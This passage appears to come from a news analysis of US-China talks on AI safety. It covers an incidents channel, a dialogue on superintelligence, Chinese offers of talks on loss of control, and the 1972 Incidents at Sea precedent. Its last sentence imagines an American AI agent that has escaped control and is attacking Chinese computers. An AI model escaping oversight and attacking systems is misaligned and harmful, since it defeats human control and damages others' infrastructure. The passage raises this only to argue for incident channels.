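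After the two leaders met again in September, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. In its own statement, Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. Neither measure limits what companies may train or release.

After visiting Shanghai, Graylin advised that proposals about loss of control would probably make little progress with Chinese regulators, and that joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse was more likely to succeed. By October, China's commerce ministry was offering talks on both the spread of dangerous AI and loss of control, if each side treated the other as an equal. This was more promising than he had expected, although the ministry made the offer while defending its own export controls.

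Distrust remains a serious obstacle. People Graylin met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement. Several of them favoured an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. Speakers at a session on cooperation suggested a more modest precedent, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for avoiding dangerous encounters while remaining rivals. A similar channel for AI incidents could let the United States warn China that an American agent had escaped and was attacking Chinese computers, even if the two governments never agreed on how fast to build new agents.
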